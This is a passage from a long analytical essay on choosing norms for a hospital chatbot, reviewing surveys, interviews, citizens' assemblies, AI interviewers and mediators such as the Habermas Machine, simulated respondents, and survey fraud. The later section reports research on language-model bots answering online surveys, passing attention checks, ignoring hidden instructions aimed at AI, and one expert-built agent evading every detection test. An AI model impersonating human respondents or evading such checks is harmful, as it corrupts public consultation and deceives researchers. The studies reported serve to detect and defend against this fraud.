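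The 137 volunteers who didn't take part would have made a better comparison. They had been just as willing to give up four days, so they come close to a control group. If the organisers had asked both groups to pick their two priorities again in December, they could have compared how much each group's choices had changed. With 40 members, though, they could have detected only differences of about 18 percentage points or more. Members reported a more favourable view of AI by the end, but we don't know whether the other volunteers' views had shifted too.

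The exercise is better evidence of which issues people raise than of what opinions they hold. It shows that 40 people given four days and an open agenda will raise issues that a list of six options leaves out. The hospital can't learn from it whether those 40 people would have answered the original questions differently.

### What twenty interviews added to the kidney choices

Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues had found in an earlier survey study that people often change their answers about who should get a kidney. To learn how people reach those answers, they recorded interviews with 20 Americans about two of the difficult pairs of patients from that survey, and reported the results in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025). Participants imagined they were on a hospital committee, said which facts about a patient should count, and explained their choices as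 they made them. They split 14 to 6 on one pair and 12 to 8 on the other.

Researchers often represent such choices with a linear model, which gives each patient a score:

score = w₁ × (years of life gained) + w₂ × (number of dependents) + …

The patient with the higher score gets the kidney, and the researcher estimates the weights, w₁ and w₂, from a person's choices. This assumes that each extra dependent adds the same amount to the score.

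Suppose a woman thinks that having a child to support should outweigh three extra years of life, but that a second child should make no further difference. To match her first opinion, the model must give each dependent more weight than three years of life. It will then also rank a parent of two above a parent of one who would live three years longer, which is the opposite of her choice, so no pair of weights can match both opinions. One participant reasoned in much this way, saying that a parent's death would cause enormous suffering whether there was one child or two.

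Half of the participants used thresholds or something similar. Some thought waiting time became important only at around five years, because the interviewer had told them that patients on dialysis live five to ten years on average. For others, the importance of one fact depended on another. Two cared about a patient's children only if the children or the patient were young.

A more flexible model could learn these patterns from enough choices, but people's reasons are harder to recover when different reasons lead to the same choice. Some participants counted past drinking against a patient because it suggested he wouldn't look after a new kidney. Others thought he should be held responsible for his drinking. Both groups would pass over a heavy drinker, but they might disagree about a man whose drinking caused his kidney disease and who then stayed sober for ten years. A survey would reveal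 the difference only if its designers had thought to include such a case, whereas participants can explain their reasons in a sentence.

People's choices also don't show what they assume about the patients. Six of the 20 participants were unsure of their decisions, and some said more information about the patients could change those decisions. Someone who pictures the dependents as toddlers in one session and as teenagers in the next may switch patients without changing her principles, which could account for some of the instability in the earlier study. Four participants changed their opinions while talking. One had ruled out working hours as irrelevant, then decided that they indicated how well a patient would live after the transplant.

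People in interviews can give reasons that didn't drive their choices, and Keswani and colleagues say they had no way to detect this. When they showed participants five descriptions of how someone might decide, many chose "assign weights to each feature" but couldn't say what their weights were. People's comments while deciding were more useful than their later descriptions of how they decided. The study had no comparison group that made the same choices in silence, so it can't show whether talking changed the decisions. It identifies what is missing from a record of choices, but doesn't establish that interviews would produce a better rule for allocating kidneys.

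### Whether to tell a patient he has cancer

Two linked studies from Los Angeles addressed almost exactly the question in the hospital case, and some people took part in both.

For the survey in *Ethnicity and Attitudes Toward Patient Autonomy* (1995), Blackhall, Murphy and colleagues recruited 800 people aged 65 and over at 31 senior centres, 200 from each of four ethnic groups. Interviewers from the same ethnic group as the participants described a patient whose cancer had spread and whose doctor believed it was incurable. They asked whether the doctor should tell the patient about the cancer, whether the doctor should say that the patient would probably die, and who should decide about life support.

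| Group | Tell the patient about the cancer | Tell the patient that death is likely | Patient should decide about life support |
|---|---|---|---|
| African American | 89% | 63% | 60% |
| European American | 87% | 69% | 65% |
| Mexican American | 65% | 48% | 41% |
| Korean American | 47% | 35% | 28% |

(The paper's summary gives the first figure as 88%.) In every group, at least 90% wanted the doctor to tell the family. The disagreement was about whether the doctor should also tell the patient.

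A developer might read the table and have the chatbot inform European American patients but leave it to Korean American families whether to inform the patient. That rule would go against the opinion of 47% of the Korean Americans in the survey, while informing all Korean American patients would go against the opinion of the other 53%. The margin of error is about seven points, so the survey can't show which policy more Korean Americans would reject. Opinion also varied within groups. Among Korean Americans aged 81 and over, 25% favoured telling the patient about the cancer, compared with 52% of those who were younger. Among Mexican Americans, 83% of those who used more English and mixed more with "Anglos" favoured it, compared with 60% of the rest.

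The sample was not random, and the figures are three decades old. Norms in this area can change quickly. Blackhall and colleagues cite a 1961 survey in which 90% of American doctors didn't tell patients they had cancer, and a 1979 repeat in which 97% had a policy of telling them.

In the project's second year, the team interviewed 80 of the 800 again, for two hours each. *A Discourse of Relationships in Bioethics* (Frank, Blackhall and colleagues, 1998) uses one of these interviews to explain an apparent contradiction in the survey. Among Korean Americans, 78% had agreed that doctors should never switch off life support, because a miracle is always possible, but only 14% would have wanted doctors to resuscitate them if they were in a hopeless coma. A pollster might have attributed this to confusion, or to opinions made up on the spot.

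Hye-ran Kim, a 79-year-old who had moved from Seoul 12 years earlier, had given typical answers. She told the interviewer that she would rather die sooner than have treatment prolong her pain. But she said the decision would belong to her children, and good children would ask for the treatment. When the interviewer suggested that this was contradictory, she agreed, and said it was still the right thing to do. She stated a preference about her own death, which is what the 14% measured, but she also held a norm about what relatives owe each other, which the 78% seems to have reflected.

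She had once been in a position like the man's. Her family arranged an operation for her without telling her that she had cancer, and told her only two years later. She had been curious at the time, but thought they had done a good thing. On another occasion, a nurse told her that a growth on her eyelid was cancer, and she began putting her affairs in order before learning that the diagnosis was wrong. Other Korean Americans in the study said that dying patients often work out the truth while their families go on protecting them from it.

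Everyone the team interviewed had already answered the survey, so the researchers could compare each person's interview with their survey answers. But they chose 18 of the 20 Korean American interviewees for giving survey answers typical of the group, so the interviews probably reveal less about Korean Americans who would tell the patient. Frank and colleagues call the interviews ethnographic, but they report only what people said and did not observe families on a ward. Mrs Kim's answers also depended on the questions. She didn't want to sign a document refusing treatment in advance, said she would after the interviewer argued for it, then added that she didn't know what her children would do about it.

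What families do can also differ from what patients want. Tse, Chong and Fok (2004) report that many Chinese families object to telling a patient the truth and that doctors often go along with them, although a population study in Hong Kong found that most people wanted to be told.

### An answer for the man with the scan

Blackhall and colleagues advise doctors to ask patients whether they want to hear about their illness and make the decisions themselves or leave this to their families. Tse and colleagues similarly think doctors should tell patients as much as they want and are ready to hear, whatever the family prefers. Frank and colleagues add that handing control to one's family can be an exercise of autonomy, and many of their interviewees personally preferred it.

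Together these suggest that the daughter's request to the ward staff shouldn't bind the chatbot, but the same request from her father should. The hospital could ask every patient at registration, before any test, who should receive the results and in how much detail, and give the chatbot the answer. Because everyone is asked, patients can't infer anything about their condition from the question. It is also gentler than a conversation about dying, which Mrs Kim thought people shouldn't have in advance except for research.

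If nobody has asked the man, the chatbot could offer to explain the whole report now or to help him go through it with his doctor and his daughter. If he wants it now, the chatbot should explain it and add that a doctor needs to confirm what it means, because people can suffer over a mistaken diagnosis, as Mrs Kim did.

A drawback of this answer is that some patients will say yes out of curiosity and later wish their families had kept quiet. But letting relatives decide would keep the truth from patients who want it, and even in the group most opposed to disclosure, nearly half thought the patient should know. In *Delivering serious news in palliative care and its relationship with moral distress*, physicians reported moral conflict over withholding information at a family's request more often than over anything else.

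### Preferences against reasons

OpenAI assumed that people's reasons would add something to their rankings, so its survey collected both. In *Beyond Preferences*, Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues (2026) tested a version of this idea by building two constitutions of ten principles each.

The first constitution came from an existing method called Inverse Constitutional AI. A language model takes a person's pick between two responses, generates principles that could explain it, and keeps those that best predict the other picks in the dataset. For the second constitution, the model also used people's written reasons for their picks, and it drew half of the principles from the PRISM participants' descriptions of how AI should behave.

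One of their examples shows why raters' reasons matter. A user types "I have a flurk in my glooben!" and two chatbots politely ask what this means. The rater preferred the longer reply because the shorter one seemed "a little snarky" in asking the user to rephrase the question in English. A model given only the rater's choice might infer that people like detail.

The researchers recruited 101 people online. Of the 51 who compared the whole constitutions, 41 preferred the second for themselves, and 40 preferred it for governing AI across the United States. On moral grounding, 43 rated the second higher, 2 rated it lower and 6 rated the two equally.

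The other 50 people rated principles individually, without seeing the full lists, and the advantage disappeared. On all nine questions, principles from the constitution that the first group had rejected received slightly higher average ratings, though only the difference on fairness was statistically significant. Bell and colleagues conclude that a constitution is more than the sum of its parts. The two lists suggest an explanation. Nearly all the principles in the rejected constitution are about writing clear, detailed and relevant answers. Few people would object to any one of them, but a reader who sees all ten will notice that none mentions harm or bias.

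The study is weaker evidence that reasons improve on preferences, because the second constitution used the PRISM participants' statements of their values as well as people's reasons. Those statements mentioned safety about four times as often as the reasons did (10.7% against 2.5%) and fairness about 16 times as often (11.5% against 0.7%). All 70 comments that mentioned safety, ethics or fairness came from people who preferred the second constitution. The value statements may therefore account for most of its lead. A third constitution, built from picks and reasons alone, would help separate the two effects.

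Bell and colleagues also trained a model on each constitution. The models scored almost the same on standard tests of knowledge and social bias. But on 100 prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model trained on the first constitution made harmful or violent suggestions in 37% of its responses, compared with 11% for the other model. The researchers labelled these responses themselves to avoid exposing survey participants to toxic material. Neither constitution covers breaking bad news, so the experiment doesn't show which model would have treated the man better.

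### A fair test

The hospital could combine the best features of these studies. It would recruit people who agree in advance to accept either assignment, even if it takes a weekend, and then assign them by lottery to a survey or an assembly. Both groups would contain the same kind of volunteer, so the comparison between the methods would be fair, though the results might not apply to people who would never volunteer.

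One persuasive nurse could sway an assembly of any size, so a single assembly wouldn't be enough. Ten assemblies of 20 people would be more informative than one of 200. Ethnographers study wards rather than individuals, so the lottery would have to choose wards for fieldwork, and the survey and assemblies would need to recruit patients and families from similar wards.

Everyone would consider the same ten situations, including the man's scan. Participants could add others, as the Swiss members did, but the hospital should judge these separately. Someone then has to turn each set of results into rules, and a good drafter could make any method look successful, so two drafters could work independently on each set, with the same page limit. If the rules they wrote from the same assembly's conclusions differed more than the rules from different methods did, the choice of drafter would matter more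 than the choice of method.

Six months later, the hospital would ask the participants which rules they still endorse. Each participant should judge all the documents without knowing where they came from, because people tend to like what they have made. The Swiss members, for example, rated their own report 10.4 out of 11 on average. It would be more impressive if survey participants came to accept an assembly's rules after reading the reasons for them than if the assembly's own members did.

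The hospital would also train the same starting model on each document several times, because training is partly random. Patients, relatives and nurses would then compare the models' replies without knowing which document each model was trained on. If people really prefer one model 60% of the time, about 200 independent comparisons would give the hospital a four-in-five chance of detecting that preference.

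Even this test isn't neutral, because a rater who picks the better of two replies is answering a survey. Supporters of deliberation would want the raters to discuss the cases first, and an ethnographer would rather watch what happens in families after a patient has read the chatbot's explanation. The hospital could use all three measures, but different models might do best on each, so it should decide before the test which measure it would act on.

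## AI as interviewer, mediator and stand-in

Most hospitals could not afford a test with ten assemblies, months of fieldwork and a team of drafters. Language models can now do some of this work cheaply, in three roles. As an interviewer, a model asks people questions and follows up on their answers. As a mediator, it reads a group's opinions and drafts a statement that the members might all accept. As a stand-in, it predicts what people would say without anyone asking them. An interviewer can misreport people and a mediator can steer them, but those people can at least object to what the model has written. People it stands in for may never find out what answers it gave on their behalf.

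### A chatbot that asks about values

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, used a GPT-4 chatbot as an interviewer to build what they call a moral graph. They had noticed that people asked about their values tend to offer slogans or rules, such as "Abortion is murder", so the chatbot instead asked what a person pays attention to when making a choice of this kind. If the person couldn't say, it asked about a time when they had lived by the value, or about someone they admired.

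The chatbot then set aside anything that was only a means to an end. Someone choosing a restaurant for a reunion with an old friend wants it to be open and quiet enough for an intimate conversation, but only the wish for intimacy shows what they value. The chatbot wrote the remaining criteria on a "values card", which the person could edit. A participant who began with "patients have a right to the truth" might end up with a card about noticing what the man already suspects and giving him openings to ask for more, which would guide a chatbot better than the word "honesty".

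GPT-4 next wrote short stories in which a fictional person moves from one value to another, and participants judged whether that person had become wiser. Klingefjord and colleagues call a new value wiser if it clarifies what mattered about the old one, or balances it against something else that matters. If most participants thought the person had become wiser, the researchers drew an arrow from the old value to the new one and labelled it with a context, such as "when advising someone in distress".

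To rank the values, they used PageRank, the formula Google originally used to rank web pages. A value scores highly if many arrows point to it, especially from other high-scoring values. Suppose some participants judge "let him decide how much to hear" wiser than "tell him everything", and others judge "tell him everything" wiser than "keep his spirits up". Both judgements raise the score of "let him decide how much to hear", although nobody compared it with "keep his spirits up".

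The trial involved 500 Americans, representative by age, sex and political affiliation. Each chose one of three questions: a Christian girl asking whether to have an abortion, a parent whose son refuses to do his homework, or someone asking what weapons the rioters of 6 January used. The typical participant took 15 minutes, and 97% produced a card. After merging duplicates, the researchers had 85 values and 100 arrows. Only one small set of judgements was circular. Of the participants, 89.1% felt well represented, and 89% thought their own value was in a fair position.

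The ranking may also give weight to relevant experience without anyone choosing experts in advance. In 60 of the conversations about abortion, the participant mentioned having had or considered one. The value that came up most often in those conversations, "informed autonomy", rose in the PageRank ranking as more people took part, but slipped slightly in a simple count of votes. The hospital would like a method that gave this kind of weight to the experience of relatives who had once kept a diagnosis secret. But the evidence covers only one value on one question, and that value came up in only about 13 of the 60 conversations (22%).

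The stories are the weakest part of the method. Klingefjord and colleagues had GPT-4 present each change of values as a gain in wisdom, and participants then agreed that it was. The researchers acknowledge that a convincing story might sway people. They could test this by having GPT-4 also write a story for the opposite change. If majorities approved of those stories too, the arrows would mostly reflect GPT-4's storytelling skill.

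### Eighty thousand interviews

Anthropic has used Claude to interview far more people. Anthropic (2025) first tried Anthropic Interviewer on 1,250 professionals, who each spent 10 to 15 minutes discussing how they used AI at work. Claude drafted the questions, researchers edited them, and Claude then ran the interviews and helped to analyse them. Later in December 2025, the company invited Claude's users to be interviewed, and 80,508 people in 159 countries took part, in 70 languages. It published the results in March 2026 as *What 81,000 people want from AI*.

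Claude asked everyone the same main questions but adapted its follow-ups. Some people said they wanted AI to deal with their email, and when Claude asked what that would make possible, they talked about spending time with their families. A questionnaire would probably have recorded only a wish for productivity. Some of the concerns bear directly on a chatbot's norms, with 11.7% of people worrying that AI is too restricted and 10.8% that it is too agreeable. A developer who fixes one of these problems could easily make the other worse.

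The participants already found Claude useful enough to keep using it, and the interviewer asked about their hopes before their fears. Claude conducted the interviews and sorted the answers into categories, so anything it tends to misunderstand could have affected both the interviews and the results.

An interview with set questions differs from fieldwork even when the follow-ups are good. An ethnographer on a hospital ward can drop her questions in the second week if she has thought of better ones while there. She also sees what people do. In the 2025 study, 65% of the professionals said that AI mainly helped them with tasks rather than doing the tasks for them, but only 47% of the tasks in Anthropic's records of Claude conversations were of that kind. These were different groups of people, so the professionals may have described their own habits accurately, which an observer could have checked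 by watching them work.

One of the scientists, a microbiologist, had to start each step of a procedure when the cells reached a particular colour. The microbiologist said the differences in colour "have to be seen to be understood". The interview uncovered this tacit knowledge, but the interviewer had no way of learning it.

Anthropic now says it may combine people's interview answers with aggregated summaries of how they use Claude. This would help it compare what people say with what they do in chats with Claude, but not with what they do elsewhere.

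There is little evidence so far on how AI interviewers compare with human ones. In *Can AI interview?*, Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 41 university students to a text chat with one or the other about times they had needed academic help. The AI asked more than twice as many questions and got about 65% more text from each student. Raters found no difference in how specific the answers were, but the study was so small that it could have missed a difference of up to three quarters of a point on a five-point scale.

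Both the human interviewers and the AI were at a disadvantage in this comparison. The two human interviewers were not experts, and in a text chat they couldn't use their voices or watch a student's face. The AI was a small model running on the researchers' own server, and the best current models would probably do better.

In *AI-Conducted Interviews in Empirical Software Engineering* (2026), 19 of 66 respondents found the questions too generic, and 19 thought the AI interviewer wasn't sensitive enough to their answers. The paper advises against relying on AI interviews alone for sensitive topics, which would include a family's secret about a dying father. But several of the people Anthropic interviewed liked talking to AI because it didn't judge them, so a daughter who would never discuss her father with a researcher might do so with a chatbot.

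### Thick description by machine

In *Meaning Is Not A Metric*, Kommers, Antoniak and colleagues (2025) want language models to help write thick descriptions. They argue that large institutions rely on numbers, such as a hospital's readmission rate, because until now only numbers could be compared across thousands of cases. These numbers leave out what an illness means to patients and their families. Language models can process large amounts of text, so they propose using them as "cultural critics at scale", alongside human experts.

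Kommers and colleagues' most concrete suggestion builds on qualitative coding, a standard method in social science. A researcher who studies anger online might write a paragraph describing how enraged people use punctuation, then score each post from 0 to 3 on how well it fits that description. Under their proposal, a model would write a new coding guide for each setting and apply it, while human coders check a sample.

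The hospital could give such a model a thousand transcripts of consultations and ask what doctors do before they reveal a result. If doctors on other wards also begin by asking who has come along, the model might find the pattern, and the hospital would learn that its ethnographer's ward wasn't unusual. But a transcript wouldn't show the father looking out of the window while his son answered for him. And a score from 0 to 3 is still a thin description, even if it is based on a thick one.

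Kommers and colleagues propose to automate only part of the work, and they leave open whether models can match human interpreters. They warn that a model could apply one culture's standards to another in a way that is harder to notice than a crude statistic. If the method succeeded, a government could use it to search people's messages for forbidden opinions. They also accept that powerful institutions might ignore a better description, which is roughly what Forsythe saw happen to the fieldwork on migraine.

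They add that meanings change, and that language models will help change them. If patients on a ward already ask chatbots about their scans, a model's description of the ward will partly be a description of the influence of models like itself.

### The Habermas Machine

The best-known AI mediator comes from Google DeepMind. Its name refers to the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who thought that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would come to agree. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom, usually in groups of five. For each question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, the procedure took about 15 minutes:

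1. Each member privately writes a short paragraph giving an opinion and the reasons for it.
2. A language model drafts many possible group statements from these paragraphs.
3. Another model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, judging by what that member wrote.
4. The system counts the predicted rankings as votes in a ranked-choice election and shows the group the drafts that do best.
5. Members rank these themselves, and each writes a private criticism of the winner.
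6. The system uses the criticisms to write new statements, which the members rank. They then choose between the original winner and the revised one.

The members never talk to each other.

The researchers compared the machine with human mediators in 75 groups. Each mediator was a participant who had some training and could earn a bonus for writing popular statements. Members preferred the machine's statement to the mediator's 56% of the time. This modest lead over amateurs doesn't show that the machine would beat a professional. In other groups, members preferred the revised statement to the original about two thirds of the time.

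Members' own opinions also moved closer together. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the difference in size between the two sides, so a group that splits 80/20 scores 60 and an evenly divided group scores zero. The score rose by about eight points on average. In one set of groups, the proportion that were unanimous rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

As a control, another 372 people read and rated one another's opinions without a mediator, and their agreement didn't change. Polis's designers hope that people will move towards agreement as they see what others think, but seeing others' opinions wasn't enough here. With mediation, opinions converged even in the rounds that human mediators won, so the procedure may matter more than the AI.

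Convergence is not always an improvement. The researchers trained the machine to write statements that people would endorse, and a group discussing the man's scan might endorse "The chatbot should be honest while respecting the family", which doesn't settle what the chatbot should tell him. Members had no briefing and no experts to question, and the machine doesn't check facts, so Tessler and colleagues admit that ill-informed opinions may produce an ill-informed statement. They also ran a "virtual citizens' assembly" with 200 people chosen to represent the British population, but it lasted only three hours and had no expert testimony either. The machine supplies one part of what leads to considered judgement, and an organiser would have to add the rest, including briefings and expert testimony.

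The results on minorities are encouraging but limited. On average, 29% of a divided group held the minority view, which had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 after the criticisms. Majorities still grew more often than minorities, in 29 to 32% of rounds compared with 20 to 26%.

"Minority" here means the people who were outnumbered in their group of five. If a community makes up 2% of the population, a random group of five has only about a 10% chance of including anyone from it. The other groups would write their statements about the man and his scan without hearing from families like his.

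Critics have since asked what people lose when they deliberate through a machine. *Computation and Deliberation*, in Communications of the ACM, argues that AI should strengthen the human and relational side of democratic participation. Tessler and colleagues accept that people who never meet miss body language and the chance to form relationships. Someone who heard the daughter explain her request in person might understand it in a way they could not from even a well-drafted paragraph.

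The Collective Intelligence Project's Global Dialogues give AI a smaller role, as facilitator and translator. They reach well beyond Britain, but if the 10,000 participants were spread evenly over six dialogues and 70 countries, each dialogue would include about 24 people per country, too few to show what any one country thinks. Translation can also hide disagreement. If one language has a single word for "not telling" and another separates tactful silence from concealment, people may be voting on different statements without knowing it.

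*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?*, an essay about the Habermas Machine, warns that the model may predict rankings less accurately for people who write in non-standard English or struggle to explain themselves. The simulated election in steps 3 and 4 would then count the wrong votes for them. This matters because the election did more than any other component to produce statements that people endorsed. The essay suggests letting each vote reflect how uncertain the model is. Group members can also correct a bad prediction, because they rank and criticise the statements afterwards.

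### Answers that nobody gave

A language model can also simulate survey respondents. In the simplest version, a researcher tells the model to answer as, say, a 79-year-old Korean American widow in Los Angeles, and repeats this with other descriptions to collect a thousand answers.

A model can predict a person's answers better when it has more information about them. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Park, Zou and colleagues gave a model the transcripts of two-hour interviews with 1,052 Americans and had it answer a standard social survey as each of them. It matched about 69% of their answers. The participants matched 81% of their own answers when they retook the survey two weeks later, so the researchers put the model's accuracy at 85% (0.69 divided by 0.81). This is impressive, but the method requires a long interview with each person.

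Later results were weaker. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) ran 19 studies with Americans and with simulations based on extensive data about the same people. *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins Reveals Strengths, Weaknesses and Opportunities for Further Improvement* reports an average correlation of only about 0.2 between the people's answers and the simulations' answers. The simulations' answers varied less than real people's and were more accurate for people who were better educated, richer or politically moderate.

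In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2025) studied 16 demographic identities with 3,200 participants. When they asked models to speak as a member of a group, the answers were too uniform and often resembled what outsiders imagine the group would say.

Uniform answers from a model would seriously mislead the hospital. In the Los Angeles survey, 47% of the older Korean Americans thought a doctor should tell the patient about his cancer. If a model always gave the group's majority answer, that figure would be 0%.

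Language models have improved greatly since these studies, so the figures may understate what the best ones can do now. However, the 2026 test on Reddit communities suggests they still struggle with particular groups.

A milder kind of stand-in, which Remesh uses, predicts only the votes that real participants didn't cast, partly from how similar people voted. Suppose 300 people take part, and six of them come from families where relatives hear a diagnosis before the patient does. All six would reject the statement "The AI should always tell a patient the truth directly", but only one of them sees it. The other five have voted like the majority on everything else, so the model predicts that they agree with it, and the group appears to support the statement five to one. If every other prediction is right, the overall result is still wrong by less than two percentage points, and a check of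 the model's general accuracy would barely reflect the mistake.

Konya, Ovadya and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Alignment*, used Remesh to find out what Americans want from chatbots in conversations about mental health. GPT-4 drafted objectives from statements that were written by about 300 people and had support across different groups. Votes predicted by Remesh may have influenced which statements GPT-4 worked from. Seven mental health experts refined the objectives, and about 300 members of the public voted on them. Support for the final sets averaged 96 to 98%, and was at least 92% in every group the researchers checked, including each age group, religion and political party.

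The experts then wrote rules they thought would achieve these objectives. Konya and colleagues asked the public about the goal and the experts about the means because someone who rates replies to a person in crisis may want that person to survive but be wrong about which reply would help. When a model used the experts' rules to score 65 test replies, its scores correlated strongly with the experts' own assessments (0.84).

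The division works less well when two goals conflict. Konya and colleagues scored each rule by taking the share of experts who thought it would help a goal, subtracting the share who thought it would hurt, and averaging the results across all the goals. Suppose the only two goals are that patients understand their condition and that they don't suffer unnecessary distress. If every expert thinks that "explain the scan in full" helps the first and hurts the second, the rule scores (1 − 1) / 2 = 0 and has no effect on how the system grades a reply. The public has endorsed both goals, but nobody has asked it which should take priority.

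Konya and colleagues suggest that a superhuman intelligence might one day assist or replace the experts. It could also, in principle, replace the public.

### If the predictions were perfect

Suppose that all these errors disappeared. There would then be a simple argument for no longer asking people:

1. A norm should be one that people would endorse after reflection.
2. A perfect predictor could say what that is for everyone, including people who never answer surveys or whose opinions are rare.
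3. Asking people directly would be slower, more expensive and less accurate.
4. So developers should use the predictor and stop asking.

Heidari and Mohseni (2026), in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, respond to a similar argument about who should choose the questions that scientists study. They accept, for the sake of argument, that an AI could understand human values perfectly, but they draw an analogy with elections. Even if an AI could predict the winner with certainty, its prediction would not replace the election, because the result gets its authority from citizens deliberating and voting. A norm for chatbots may likewise get part of its authority from people having decided on it.

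Heidari and Mohseni also argue that communities settle what matters by deliberating, so values are not fixed facts to be discovered. This is less persuasive if a predictor could perfectly forecast how the deliberation would end. Even then, the point about authority holds. A surgeon who is certain that a patient would agree to an operation still has to ask. OpenAI applies the same principle to individual users when it tells its models not to treat a predicted decision as one the user has made.

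A defender of prediction could point out that nobody elects the company staff who write a chatbot's norms today, and argue that a predictor taking everyone into account might serve the public better. Heidari and Mohseni agree that AI could help by collecting preferences and making proposals, but they think poor participation is a reason to include more people.

Their reply also counts against citizens' assemblies, because the man's daughter took no part in an assembly of 40 strangers, just as she took no part in a machine's prediction. The assembly still has some authority that the predictor lacks, because she could have been selected for it and its members gave reasons, but it has less authority than an election in which she could vote.

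Not every norm needs that much authority. Heidari and Mohseni would leave many routine choices to AI, as long as people set the standards and can overrule it. A good prediction is enough to decide whether a chatbot should use bullet points, but not to decide what it should tell the man about his scan, and there it can ask him instead.

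## Manipulation by participants, outsiders and bots

Asking people gives a norm an authority that predicting their answers can't, but only if real people answer sincerely. Some participants and outsiders will try to manipulate the process, which here means changing the result by misreporting their views, taking part several times under different names, or performing for the researcher. Arguing for a norm is not manipulation, even if the argument is bad.

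Most people who fake survey answers want the payment, but a few only want to influence the result. For example, a company that sells scan-reading software might fake answers because it wants chatbots to explain every report a patient pastes in. Making the payment not worth the effort of fraud stops people who want the money, but it doesn't stop a company like this.

### Surveys answered by bots

To manipulate an online survey, an attacker needs accounts that the survey company accepts and a way to answer the questions. Language models can now answer them very cheaply, as the political scientist Westwood (2025) showed in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*. His program gives a model an invented person's age, education, state and party, along with a memory of its earlier answers. The program passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention checks, which researchers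 use to catch careless participants. When a question told humans to type 17 and language models to type the first five digits of pi, it always typed 17. It also usually answered that it could not do things that few people can, such as reciting the Constitution.

Westwood generated most of these answers without running the part of the program that imitates human typing and mouse movements. The pass rates therefore show that the answers look human, but are weaker evidence that the program's typing and mouse movements would.

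Each survey cost about five cents to complete. Westwood calculated that 10 to 52 false respondents could have changed which candidate led in seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 American election. Those polls averaged about 1,600 respondents. The hospital's survey result would be just as easy to reverse. If 520 of 1,000 people wanted the frank reply, 41 added opponents would change the majority, for about two dollars in model use.

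Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that passing one survey is much easier than lasting on a managed panel, where a bot would need a believable history and would have to get past checks that compare its behaviour across surveys. One of them works for Prolific, a company that recruits paid participants, and another used to advise it. Their objection is still a good one, because Westwood didn't test whether a bot could last on a panel, and he concedes that an attacker would need to create accounts and get the panel to select them.

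Estimates of how many bots are already taking surveys vary. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a study, funded by Prolific, that flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, but 16% of 400 responses from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid jobs. Westwood pointed out that Prolific had a financial stake in the result and hadn't let outsiders examine its detection tool.

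An independent test followed in October 2026, in Zhang, Walatka and colleagues' *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*. They first had 211 people take a survey in person to learn how often humans fail tests meant to catch AI, then chose five tests that worked well. One measures typing rhythm, and another hides an instruction in transparent text that people can't see but software can read. Of the people tested in person, 2.4% failed at least one of the five, compared with 6% of respondents on Prolific and 41% on Mechanical Turk, with five other platforms in between. Some of those who failed were probably humans who had looked up or pasted in an answer.

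The suspect responses also raised the average rating of how ethical it is to use AI to complete surveys. The average on Mechanical Turk was 2.33, but it fell to 1.22 once the researchers removed the responses that had failed a test. The in-person average was 0.86. Contamination may therefore do particular harm in surveys about AI, because it can push the answers in AI's favour rather than just adding noise.

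The tests caught every agent built by experts who didn't know what the tests contained. Another expert, who knew the tests and could practise on the survey, built an agent that was never caught, though the expert did not try to get past one of the five tests, Google's reCAPTCHA. Each run took 22.5 minutes, compared with 8.2 for a human, and cost $6.23, while the survey paid $1. Zhang and colleagues infer that nobody could earn money this way. That should discourage people who want the payment, but the software company could easily afford 41 runs, which would cost about $255. Keeping the tests secret and changing them often, as Zhang and colleagues also recommend, would be a better defence against the company.

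### Real people with AI answers

A real participant can also ask a chatbot to write her answers. In the summer of 2025, Xu and Malkin surveyed 250 Americans about drones and privacy, recording keystrokes and pasted text (*A Penny for Your Prompts*, 2026). Suspected AI use ranged from under 10% on Prolific to over 80% on Mechanical Turk. In a Prolific pilot described in *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* (Rilla, Werner and colleagues, 2026), however, 45% of participants copied or pasted something on a page with an open question, and one of the answers began "I don't experience confusion in the same way humans do".

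These figures measure slightly different things. The 45% includes anyone who copied a question into a translator, even if they wrote the answer themselves. Neither team could know for certain who had used AI.

If participants in a survey about AI norms get their opinions from a chatbot, the developer is partly consulting a model about how models should behave. Using a chatbot only to correct grammar isn't manipulation. Participants' written reasons made OpenAI's survey more informative than a list of rankings, but they are also the easiest part to hand over to a chatbot.

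Asking people not to use AI helps somewhat. Xu and Malkin detected no AI use among the 50 Prolific participants they had asked to avoid it. Blocking copy and paste on Mechanical Turk reduced AI use but made the answers worse. Detectors that judge only the text are becoming less useful. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (Wang, Mamaev and Leckie, 2026) reports that these detectors easily spot simple AI use but do little better than chance against agents that imitate a whole person, although such agents still leave traces in their behaviour. The surest check is to have people answer aloud in a live session, but that costs more and gives them less privacy.

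Human fraud is also common. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, people buy and sell Mechanical Turk accounts on Facebook, and many respondents who look like bots are people abroad who know little English.

The least safe design is a survey that anyone with the link can answer. In *Safeguarding Data Integrity in Online Podiatry Research*, Gurr, McDougall and colleagues (2026) describe a survey on foot care in Western Australia that offered a $20 voucher. They expected about 60 responses. They got 32 in the first three weeks, but by the end of the fourth they had 2,334 and suspected that AI had written most of them. For later rounds they sent each participant a personal link, and the hospital should do the same from the start.

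### Eighteen million fake comments

People faked public opinion on a huge scale before language models could write well. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission asked for comments on repealing net neutrality, the rules that stopped internet providers from slowing down or blocking websites. It received more than 22 million, of which nearly 18 million were fake, as Arbel (2021) reported in *New York Attorney General*. An industry group had spent $4.2 million on a campaign for repeal that generated more than 8.5 million of the fake comments, or about 50 cents each. The firms it hired copied the names and addresses of real people, in one case from a data breach. A 19-year-old in California submitted 7.7 million comments against repeal.

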